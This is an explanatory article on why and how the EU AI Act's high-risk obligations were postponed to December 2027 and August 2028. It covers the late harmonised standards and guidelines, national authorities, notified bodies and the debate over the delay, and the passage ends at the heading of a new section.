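# The delay of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules: the Commission's proposal and the law that followed

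## The AI Act's high-risk rules and their original timetable

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024. The law bans a handful of AI practices and places almost no obligations on most AI systems. Most of its detailed duties for AI systems concern a class between these two, which it calls high-risk. This class includes software that ranks job applicants or helps to steer a surgical robot. The high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products.

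That start date no longer applies. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed delaying the high-risk rules until the standards and guidance companies need were ready, and until December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, accepted the delay but refused to make it depend on when the standards and guidance were ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply, sets fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product.

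### Risk tiers and the two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Eight have been illegal since February 2025, and the 2026 amendment added the ninth, which concerns AI-made sexual images. High-risk systems form the next level. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content, and minimal-risk systems have almost no duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and the delay does not affect it.

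A system's risk level depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, reports a common scholarly objection that the level depends on whether a purpose appears on a list drawn up in advance, and hardly at all on how likely or severe the harm would be in a given setting. However, a company can look up its product on a list without first measuring a risk.

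There are two such lists, both annexes to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Annex III lists sensitive uses in fields such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, law enforcement and migration. A program that sorts CVs for a recruiter is an Annex III system. Article 6 exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. Software that only puts CVs into a uniform layout could plausibly qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and a tool that scores applicants on their personal qualities will usually do so. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning and register the system.

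Annex I lists EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and that product must pass a conformity assessment by an outside body. The Commission gives AI in a surgical robot as an example. AI in a simple device that needs no outside assessment is not high-risk under Annex I.

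### What providers and deployers must do

The law divides duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it in a professional capacity. With a CV-screening tool, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

The core of the provider's duties is in Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17. A provider must:

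- run a risk management system throughout the product's life, and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until those that remain are acceptable (Article 9);
- use relevant, sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and look for bias in them and correct it (Article 10);
- write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date (Article 11);
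- build in automatic logging, so that others can later trace what the system did (Article 12);
- supply instructions that tell deployers how accurate the system is, where it fails and how to read its output (Article 13);
- design the system so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it (Article 14);
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against manipulated training data (Article 15);
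- keep a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling, incident reports and the responsibilities of staff (Article 17).

Hardly any of these requirements set a numerical threshold. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a percentage, and Article 10 does not define how representative the data must be. A company that sells a CV-screening tool, for example, must check whether past hiring data would lead the tool to mark down women, but the law does not specify which statistical test to use or how large a gap between the sexes is too large.

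Deployers have fewer obligations than providers, mostly in Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. This is one place where ordinary people would notice the delay, because the AI Act will not require employers to tell job applicants about a screening tool until 2 December 2027.

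Article 27 also requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems to assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must send the result to the market surveillance authority. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes a provider and takes on the provider's longer list of duties.

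### Conformity assessment and fines

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the requirements. Article 43 sets out who performs the assessment. For nearly all Annex III systems, including the CV-screening tool, the provider does it alone, under a procedure called internal control. For Annex I systems, the provider follows the procedure that the product law already prescribes, with the AI requirements added, so the body that examines a medical device also examines the AI inside it. Such bodies are called notified bodies and are independent organisations designated by a national authority. Once the system has passed, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

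Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are two kinds of technical rules. Otherwise they need a notified body.

Each member state sets its own penalties for breaches, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The AI Act caps the fines, both as a sum of money and as a percentage. Under the 2026 amendment, the lower of the two caps applies to companies just above the size of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, but nobody can breach the high-risk duties before they apply, so delaying those duties also delays the first possible fine for breaching them.

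### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

EU product laws usually state requirements in general terms, using words like "appropriate", and standards organisations then work out technical details that engineers can test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose experts come from industry, academia and civil society, to write standards for the AI Act in ten areas, from risk management and data quality to human oversight and conformity assessment. When a standard is finished, the Commission reviews it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

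The citation gives the standard its legal force. A system that meets a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume it satisfies the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. The presumption does not extend to other requirements, so following a cited standard on logging does not help a provider in a dispute about biased data.

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, known as common specifications, as a fallback when the standards organisations have refused its request, missed their deadline, or delivered a standard that does not meet the request or pays too little attention to fundamental rights. It may do this only if no suitable standard has been cited and none is likely to be within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A provider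 that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

Providers can still comply with the Act and sell a high-risk system without standards. Where standards are missing or incomplete, Article 17 requires the provider to document what it uses instead. For a CV-screening tool, even the assessment procedure stays the same. Complying without standards takes more work, however. The provider has to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" means for its product, and defend that reading without a presumption of conformity if an authority asks. It also risks having to redo the work if a later standard differs from its reading. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a widely known international standard for managing AI in organisations, does not solve the problem, because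 its aims and definitions do not match the AI Act's quality management rules, according to the Commission's FAQ.

The absence of standards affects some providers more than others. Without standards, a maker of biometric systems cannot use internal control and must find a notified body, which is a serious obstacle if member states have designated few or none. The 2024 text put some product manufacturers in a similar position. Certain product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has applied all the relevant standards, but the AI Act allowed this for high-risk products only if standards or common specifications also covered the Act's own requirements. The case for a delay was therefore strongest for biometrics and regulated products, and weaker for the many Annex III systems whose providers assess themselves anyway. The standards came late for all of them. Only one had appeared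 by October 2026, according to a timeline from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) page.

### The timetable of 2024

The legislature staggered the Act's start to give companies and authorities time to prepare. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* reproduces the original wording, which sets four dates.

| Date | What was to apply from then on |
|---|---|
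| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose models, governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including the duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2027 | The duties for Annex I systems |

The rules for 2025 took effect on schedule, except that fines for providers of general-purpose models were to start a year later. The original article did not mention Annex III, so the duties for those systems fell under the general date of 2 August 2026, two years after the law entered into force. Annex I systems had one more year.

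The amendment kept the AI Act's general application date, and most of the remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026. It delayed the part of the law that defines high-risk systems and sets the duties for them. Compared with the 2024 text, the delay was sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve months for Annex I systems.

### How the EU amends a law, and what was in the November 2025 package

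The Commission could not postpone these dates on its own, because they were set in a regulation and only another law could change them. A regulation is an EU law that applies directly in every member state. To change one, the Commission makes a proposal, Parliament and the Council each adopt a position on it, and the three then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must both approve the result, which then appears in the Official Journal and enters into force on the date it specifies.

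The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to publication. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and European Sources Online records that the Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023. The two agreed on a text that December, and the Act was published on 12 July 2024. The amendment took about eight months. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it was published on 24 July. The old dates remained law until the amendment entered into force three days later, so a company that stopped preparing in November 2025 would have been relying on the negotiations to succeed.

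The proposal was part of a larger digital package. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), the package contained two omnibus bills, a data strategy and a proposed regulation on digital wallets for businesses. An omnibus bill amends several laws at once. The AI omnibus, COM(2025) 836, contained the delay, other changes to the AI Act and small adjustments to the EU's civil aviation rules. The data omnibus, COM(2025) 837, would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rules on cookies and other laws on data and cybersecurity.

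The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, though accounts often treat it as an event of early 2026. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and the responsible committees in Parliament adopted theirs five days later. The name "digital omnibus" causes some confusion because people use it for the AI omnibus, the data omnibus, or both. Only the AI omnibus has become law, while the data omnibus is still under negotiation.

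## The technical standards that were not ready

The Commission requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the AI Act's text was final and fourteen months before the law appeared in the Official Journal. The two bodies had until April 2025 and missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request and moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The AI omnibus gives the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

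The Commission had been working on the revision since at least late 2024. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 6* (2024), published by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the standards work, reports that the new version would tie the request to specific articles of the finished Act. It would also clear up difficulties that had arisen during drafting, such as the meaning of "risk", a term on which much of the law depends and which the request had left open for more than a year. The Commission defined risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

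The August deadline was unrealistic when the Commission set it. Two months earlier, in April 2025, CEN and CENELEC had said that the work would probably run into 2026, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*.

### From working group to Official Journal

A European standard goes through six stages before it gives a provider any legal advantage:

1. Experts write a draft in a working group of JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint these experts. The committee may hold an internal ballot on the draft.
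2. The draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments from anyone who wants to send them, and give their own verdict.
3. The drafters deal with the comments, and the members of CEN and CENELEC hold a formal vote on the final text.
4. CEN and CENELEC ratify the text and publish it as a European standard. The prefix "prEN", which marks a draft, becomes "EN".
5. The Commission checks the standard against the AI Act and against its own request.
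6. If the standard passes, the Commission adopts a decision that cites it in the Official Journal.

Only the last stage creates the presumption of conformity, as the European Commission confirmed in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Parliament or a member state can still object that a cited standard does not fully meet the law's requirements, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

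During the first four stages, the Commission can advise on the drafts but cannot write them. In early 2026 it had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, who explained the law to the experts and commented on drafts but had no vote.

### The first standard to reach the end

One standard, EN 18286, has completed every stage of the process. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki, and CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC published it in July.

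The Commission has since cited the quality management standard. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, lists the legal act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and the date as 14 October 2026. Some accounts therefore date the standard itself to October, although the text had been on sale since the summer. A company that adopted it in August could use it as guidance but had no presumption of conformity at that point.

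EN 18286 covers only how a provider organises its work, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" is too strong. A company that sells a CV-screening tool can now follow EN 18286 and be presumed to comply with the parts of Article 17 that it covers, but the presumption does not extend to the tool's training data or accuracy.

EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the opening of its public enquiry to its citation, including about three months between publication and the Commission's decision. If another standard took as long, its draft would have to enter public enquiry by mid-December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems begin.

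### The rest of the programme

JTC 21 had 18 published documents and 35 projects under way in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public quality portal. Most of the published documents have little direct bearing on the high-risk duties. They include technical reports, which set no requirements, and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. The table lists the main standards that do bear on those duties, with the AI Act article each most closely matches.

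| Standard | Subject | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Article 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Measuring and managing bias | Article 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Article 12 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Article 13 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Article 14 |
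| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems | Article 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Article 43 |

On 21 October 2026 everything in the table except EN 18286 was still in development, with drafts at different stages. While the enquiry on EN 18286 was open, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* listed the risk management draft as the next due for enquiry, with the others to follow shortly afterwards.

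The Commission's request for standards covers only high-risk systems. By October 2026 it had not asked for standards on general-purpose models. Instead, it refers providers of those models to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### Turning "robustness" into a test

Much of the difficulty comes from the wording of the law. On robustness, for example, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. An engineer cannot test for that directly. Machine-learning researchers usually measure robustness by altering a system's inputs in some defined way and comparing its performance with how it does on ordinary inputs. Somebody has to decide which alterations to try, how large to make them and how big a drop in performance to accept.

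Suppose a tester changes the layout of 1,000 CVs but not their content, then runs them through a screening tool again. If 30 applicants drop off the shortlist, others can reproduce that figure, but Article 15 does not determine whether 3% is acceptable. A colleague who introduces spelling mistakes or replaces job titles with synonyms may get a quite different figure for the same tool.

The tester could also look for phrases that an applicant might hide in a CV to fool the software. Researchers call resistance to such tricks adversarial robustness, but Article 15 covers them under cybersecurity, so the law divides what researchers see as one field between two terms. The requirements can also conflict, because training a model to withstand manipulated inputs often makes it less accurate on normal ones. The law requires an appropriate level of both resistance and accuracy but doesn't rank them.

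Methods of measurement exist. For example, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series, ISO/IEC 24029, on assessing the robustness of neural networks. But no international standard can set the level that counts as "appropriate" under EU law.

The Commission's criteria make that gap hard to close. It assesses standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, but it should also avoid interpreting the legal requirements. A fixed limit of 3% would be precise enough, but it would interpret the word "appropriate", and the same limit would have to suit both hiring software and border control. If the standard lets each provider choose its own limit, it avoids interpreting the law but is much less useful as a test.

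In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials used this checklist to review all the drafts. They found basic faults, mainly in how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope.

An older data sheet from Portail Qualité lists prEN 18229-2 as the draft standard for accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 that number was used for transparency, and none of the major drafts had robustness in its title. The newer sheet lists only a selection of the projects, so the work on robustness may well continue under another number.

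Fundamental rights are harder still to measure. A standard for a kettle can set a maximum surface temperature, which a laboratory can check. For a hiring tool, one test of discrimination compares the shares of women and men it shortlists, and another compares how often it wrongly rejects qualified women and men. A tool can pass one test and fail the other, and choosing between them is a legal and political decision as much as a technical one. This probably helps explain why the quality management standard came first. An auditor doesn't need to know what result a test should give to check whether a company has a written procedure for testing its data.

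### Existing ISO standards and the search for consensus

CEN and CENELEC often save time by adopting international standards, but this has only partly worked for the AI Act. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 partly because of how it defines risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include a missed business target or an unexpected benefit, while the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage risk well in the ISO sense and still overlook an applicant whom its software treats unfairly.

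The committee also chose in 2024 not to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reports. Joint work would have brought in experts from countries with no stake in EU law. Working alone gave the Europeans control over the text, but they had to write more of it.

The experts drafting the standards also had to reach consensus, as standards bodies require. JTC 21 brings together companies, small-business representatives, academics, consumer groups and trade unions, which CEN and CENELEC describe as the widest participation in European AI standardisation to date. Every ballot produces comments that the experts must resolve. Two drafts put to an internal ballot in June 2025 drew a substantial number of comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, and the experts then went through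 them in a series of meetings.

Sources disagree about who these experts are. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, while 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cites a questionnaire launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half.

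The two results may differ partly because they classify people differently. A self-employed consultant, for example, could count as "independent" in one and as corporate in the other. The results can't be checked against an official list, because the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert and the Commission holds no official statistics.

The committee's composition affects whose interests the standards will reflect, but neither count shows that it caused the delay. Industry also does not hold every important post. The convenor of the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment comes from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small firms. Resources are uneven, however. The EU gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its standards work in all fields, not only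 AI.

Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The group wants the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, including public affiliations and declarations of interest. The Commission objects that those rules exclude people with a conflict of interest, which would shut out AI providers and much of the technical knowledge. It also regards minutes and drafts as the commercial property of CEN and CENELEC.

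The objection is a reasonable one to banning experts with conflicts of interest, but much less so to publishing a list of who they work for. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the courts had not yet decided whether the public interest requires access to such records. On 27 November she called on the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

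### The shortcuts of autumn 2025

By the time the second deadline had passed, CEN and CENELEC were willing to depart from their usual procedures. On 30 September 2025 their Technical Board, which oversees the standards programme, put proposals for new AI projects on hold, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two exceptional measures that the Board adopted two weeks later, intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

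One measure took the six most delayed drafts out of the normal drafting process. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish them, and the working groups would give final comments before the public enquiry. The other measure allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. In that case, the drafters would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, which they would start immediately after publication.

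According to the law firm CMS, several members of the committee warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A mistake that an organisation spots during the enquiry may remain in the published standard, and companies may build their compliance systems around that version. Consumer groups and trade unions that lack the staff to follow every meeting also depend on the enquiry more than large companies do, because it gives outsiders a fixed text and a fixed period in which to respond. CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that the measures are temporary. The Commission's review before citation is a further safeguard, though a rejection at that stage would add more time than skipping the vote had saved.

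Three weeks into the target quarter, the Official Journal had cited only one standard. That standard does not appear to have gone through the main shortcut, since the catalogue records a formal approval vote.

### Why the Commission did not write the rules itself

The AI Act allows the Commission to bypass the committee and write common specifications itself if the standards organisations miss a deadline, and CEN and CENELEC had missed two. The Commission would also have had to show that no suitable standard was likely within a reasonable time, and the promise of delivery by the end of 2026 made that harder.

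In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that it was "not planning to develop common specifications" at that stage because it valued a process that reflects the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. It said that it was worried about the delay, had urged CEN and CENELEC to act, and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards did not meet the law's requirements.

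This explains the Commission's preference better than its inaction. The Commission could have prepared common specifications on the most urgent subjects for use until the standards were ready. These would have given providers of biometric systems a way to avoid assessment by a notified body.

The Commission's officials, however, would have faced the same question of how much robustness is enough, with fewer engineers to answer it and no committee to share the responsibility. Companies might also have had to adapt twice, first to the specifications and then to the standards that replaced them. Guidance is quicker to produce and easier to correct, but following it gives no presumption of conformity, and the Commission was also late with its guidelines.

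## Late guidelines and national authorities

Besides standards, providers were waiting for the Commission to issue guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and for governments to appoint the authorities that supervise the Act and approve notified bodies. The AI Act set deadlines for both, and the Commission and most governments missed them. The EU's amending regulation gives the missing guidance, late national authorities and late standards as reasons for the postponement.

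### Guidelines on what counts as high-risk

Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Under the 2024 timetable, providers of Annex III systems would then have had six months to use the guidelines before the high-risk rules applied. The Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, three and a half months after the deadline. Negotiators had already agreed on 7 May to delay the high-risk rules.

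The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) have three parts, covering general principles, Annex I and Annex III. The Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July, ten days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun under the original timetable. If those duties had not been postponed, companies would have had to classify their systems using a draft.

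The Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). It does not appear to have done so by early December. If it keeps to the plan, providers of Annex III systems will have eleven months with the final guidelines before the high-risk rules apply. The postponement of the rules may therefore make up for the guidelines' delay, as *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026) suggests.

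The Commission's missed deadline of February 2026 for these guidelines still applies, because the amendment left Article 6(5) out of the postponement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the guidelines among the documents due by August 2027, but the law sets that date for separate guidelines on overlap with product law.

The final guidelines will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will need good reasons on file.

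### A tool that sorts job applications

Consider a tool that does nothing except sort incoming job applications into groups. It falls under Annex III, which expressly mentions software that filters applications, so it is high-risk unless the Article 6(3) exemption applies. For that, the tool must pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and meet at least one of four conditions:

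- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Whether the tool qualifies for the exemption depends on how it sorts applications. Grouping them by vacancy is clerical work, and the Act's preamble gives classifying incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task. The exemption is unavailable if the tool ranks applicants by how well they are likely to perform, because that is profiling.

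A harder case is a tool that sorts applications into two folders by whether the applicant seems to have the five years of relevant experience the advertisement asks for. The provider can argue that this is a single check a clerk could make, and that the recruiter still decides. But a recruiter with 400 applications may never open the second folder, in which case the tool has in effect rejected everyone in it. That could include an applicant who has the right experience but describes it in unusual words.

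The tool may also be profiling people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects, such as someone's performance at work. Adding up years of employment from the dates on a CV is arguably not an evaluation, but judging from a free-text description whether those years were "relevant" comes much closer.

The Act does not specify how much influence on a decision is "material", or how far a provider can rely on instructing recruiters to read both folders. The guidelines have to settle questions like these. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the draft covers intended purpose, human involvement and the Article 6(3) exemption.

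Misclassifying the tool is expensive either way. A provider that treats it as high-risk takes on the full list of duties, perhaps needlessly. A provider that claims the exemption may have to show an authority its written assessment. If the authority disagrees, the provider must bring a product already in use into line with requirements it did not design for. It can also be fined if the authority finds that it misclassified the tool to avoid those requirements.

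### National authorities

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to designate at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems once they are on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that assess systems before sale. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the designations, reported that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline.

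At most six of the 27 member states met the deadline for appointing both authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had both as of 17 June 2026, but the national laws of three of them, Italy, Slovenia and Finland, took effect after the deadline. Another twelve states had appointed one authority, announced a choice or drafted a law. The remaining six, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece, had appointed neither. Of the EU's four largest economies, only Italy had both. Germany and France were still working on legislation, and Spain, which had set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023, still lacked a notifying authority.

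Other counts differ because they track the single point of contact that each state must also name. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found contacts for only eight of the 27 states on the Commission's list in March 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum named the same eight states after the amendment appeared in July. The contacts for three of them, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, were provisional. The list may lag behind national law, since it also omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the institute counted as having both authorities.

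CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that every state complied with the duty to notify its authorities, which is hard to reconcile with six states having appointed none. One possible explanation is that the figure of around 2,000 includes existing product safety bodies. Ireland alone designated 15 existing bodies. Governments can list such bodies without passing a law to give them powers under the AI Act, so the number of authorities does not show whether any of them can open a case.

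Without a market surveillance authority, nobody at national level can use the Act's powers to demand a provider's documents, data sets or source code, order the provider to correct a system, or fine it. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also calls complaints from individuals essential to enforcement. A job applicant who suspects that a screening tool treats women unfairly, for example, needs an authority to complain to.

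The gap also affects the bodies that protect fundamental rights, which all 27 states had designated by June 2026. Under the amended Act, these bodies ask the market surveillance authority for a provider's documents. An equality body in a country without such an authority therefore cannot request documents this way, although it keeps its powers under other laws.

The lack of market surveillance authorities is a weaker reason for delaying the high-risk rules than the lack of guidelines. Nearly all providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance and can do so without a supervisor, although small firms lose a source of advice. The gap mostly hurts the people the Act is supposed to protect. It also affects rules that the amendment did not delay, such as the original prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025 but are largely unenforced in countries without an authority.

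### Notified bodies

The shortage of notified bodies is harder to quantify. The amending regulation attributes part of the burden on companies to the late "conformity assessment frameworks at national level", but does not give the number of bodies available.

An organisation that wants to assess AI systems as a notified body applies to its country's notifying authority, which checks its independence and competence and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have up to two months to object. A country without a notifying authority cannot start this process. Providers can use a notified body in another country, so not every member state needs one, but the EU needs enough of them to handle the demand.

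Makers of regulated products are in a better position than makers of biometric systems. The 2024 text allowed notified bodies that examine products such as medical devices under product laws to assess the AI in them too, if their existing approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. The amendment keeps this arrangement but requires those bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

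The wording may leave a gap. The regulation's preamble describes the arrangement as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the duties for Annex I systems begin. The article sets only a deadline for applying and does not specify whether a body that applied in time but is still waiting for a decision in August 2028 may continue to assess AI systems. A manufacturer that wants certainty would have to check its notified body's status well before then.

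Biometric systems have no such arrangement. Their providers need a body designated specifically under the AI Act unless they can use internal control. The amendment added a list of codes that define what each body may assess, with separate codes for remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. The list appeared sixteen months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. In that time a state may have to appoint an authority, the authority has to approve a body, and the body has to assess its first systems.

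### The Commission's new deadlines

The amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the overlap between the AI Act and product law by 1 August 2027. They should explain how a manufacturer of, for example, medical devices can build the Act's requirements into its existing risk and quality management. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must issue guidance and a voluntary template for the plan that each provider needs to monitor its system after sale.

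| Guidance | Due | Time before Annex III duties | Time before Annex I duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 2 February 2026, missed; now planned for the end of 2026 | 11 months | 19 months |
| Overlap with product law | 1 August 2027 | Does not concern them | 12 months |
| Monitoring after sale | 2 September 2027 | 3 months | 11 months |

Three months is very little time to prepare the monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation that must be ready before a system goes on the market. For example, the provider of a CV-screening tool may need employers to send it data on which applicants were shortlisted. It could then have to change its contracts with those employers and work out how to protect applicants' data.

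The 2024 text required a binding template by 2 February 2026, six months before the duties for Annex III systems were to start. The legislature postponed those duties by sixteen months but the guidance by nineteen, which cut the gap between them from six months to three. If the Commission is a few months late, as it was with the classification guidelines, the guidance will appear after the duties have begun.

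Guidelines on the requirements themselves, such as risk management and data quality, would be the most useful to a provider with no standards to follow, but they have no deadline. The Commission has announced such guidelines, and the amendment's preamble calls for it to have support "in place in due time", but a preamble does not create an enforceable deadline.

### Who should bear the cost of missed deadlines

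One objection to the delay is that it rewards public institutions for failing to do their work. The Commission and most governments missed legal deadlines, and the law then postponed companies' duties. The amendment does not penalise the institutions or set a new date for appointing authorities. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against governments that fail to appoint them, but it could already do that before the delay. Job applicants and borrowers, who also had no part in the failure, must wait longer for protection.

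The counterargument is that companies should not have to pay for late guidelines. The provider of the two-folder tool, for instance, could have spent heavily on compliance in early 2026 and then learned from the guidelines that its product was exempt. Niestadt reports that SMEunited, which represents small firms, argued that these firms need standards and practical guidance from the Commission before the rules apply. The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

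As with the missing standards, this reply is much weaker for companies that know their product is high-risk and are allowed to assess it themselves. A company hardly needs a technical standard or a national authority before it can tell applicants that a clearly high-risk tool helped to judge them. In the Commission's consultation before the proposal, small and medium-sized firms asked for more guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

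The legislature could also have protected companies without postponing every duty. The rules for general-purpose models are a precedent. The code of practice for their providers was due on 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, just over three weeks before the rules took effect. The rules still took effect on time, but under the 2024 text the Commission could not impose fines for another year. The legislature could have set a similar period without fines for high-risk systems, and a longer delay for those that need a notified body. Companies would then have had time to correct honest mistakes while applicants gained their right to be told.

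## The Commission's proposal: rules that start when the tools are ready

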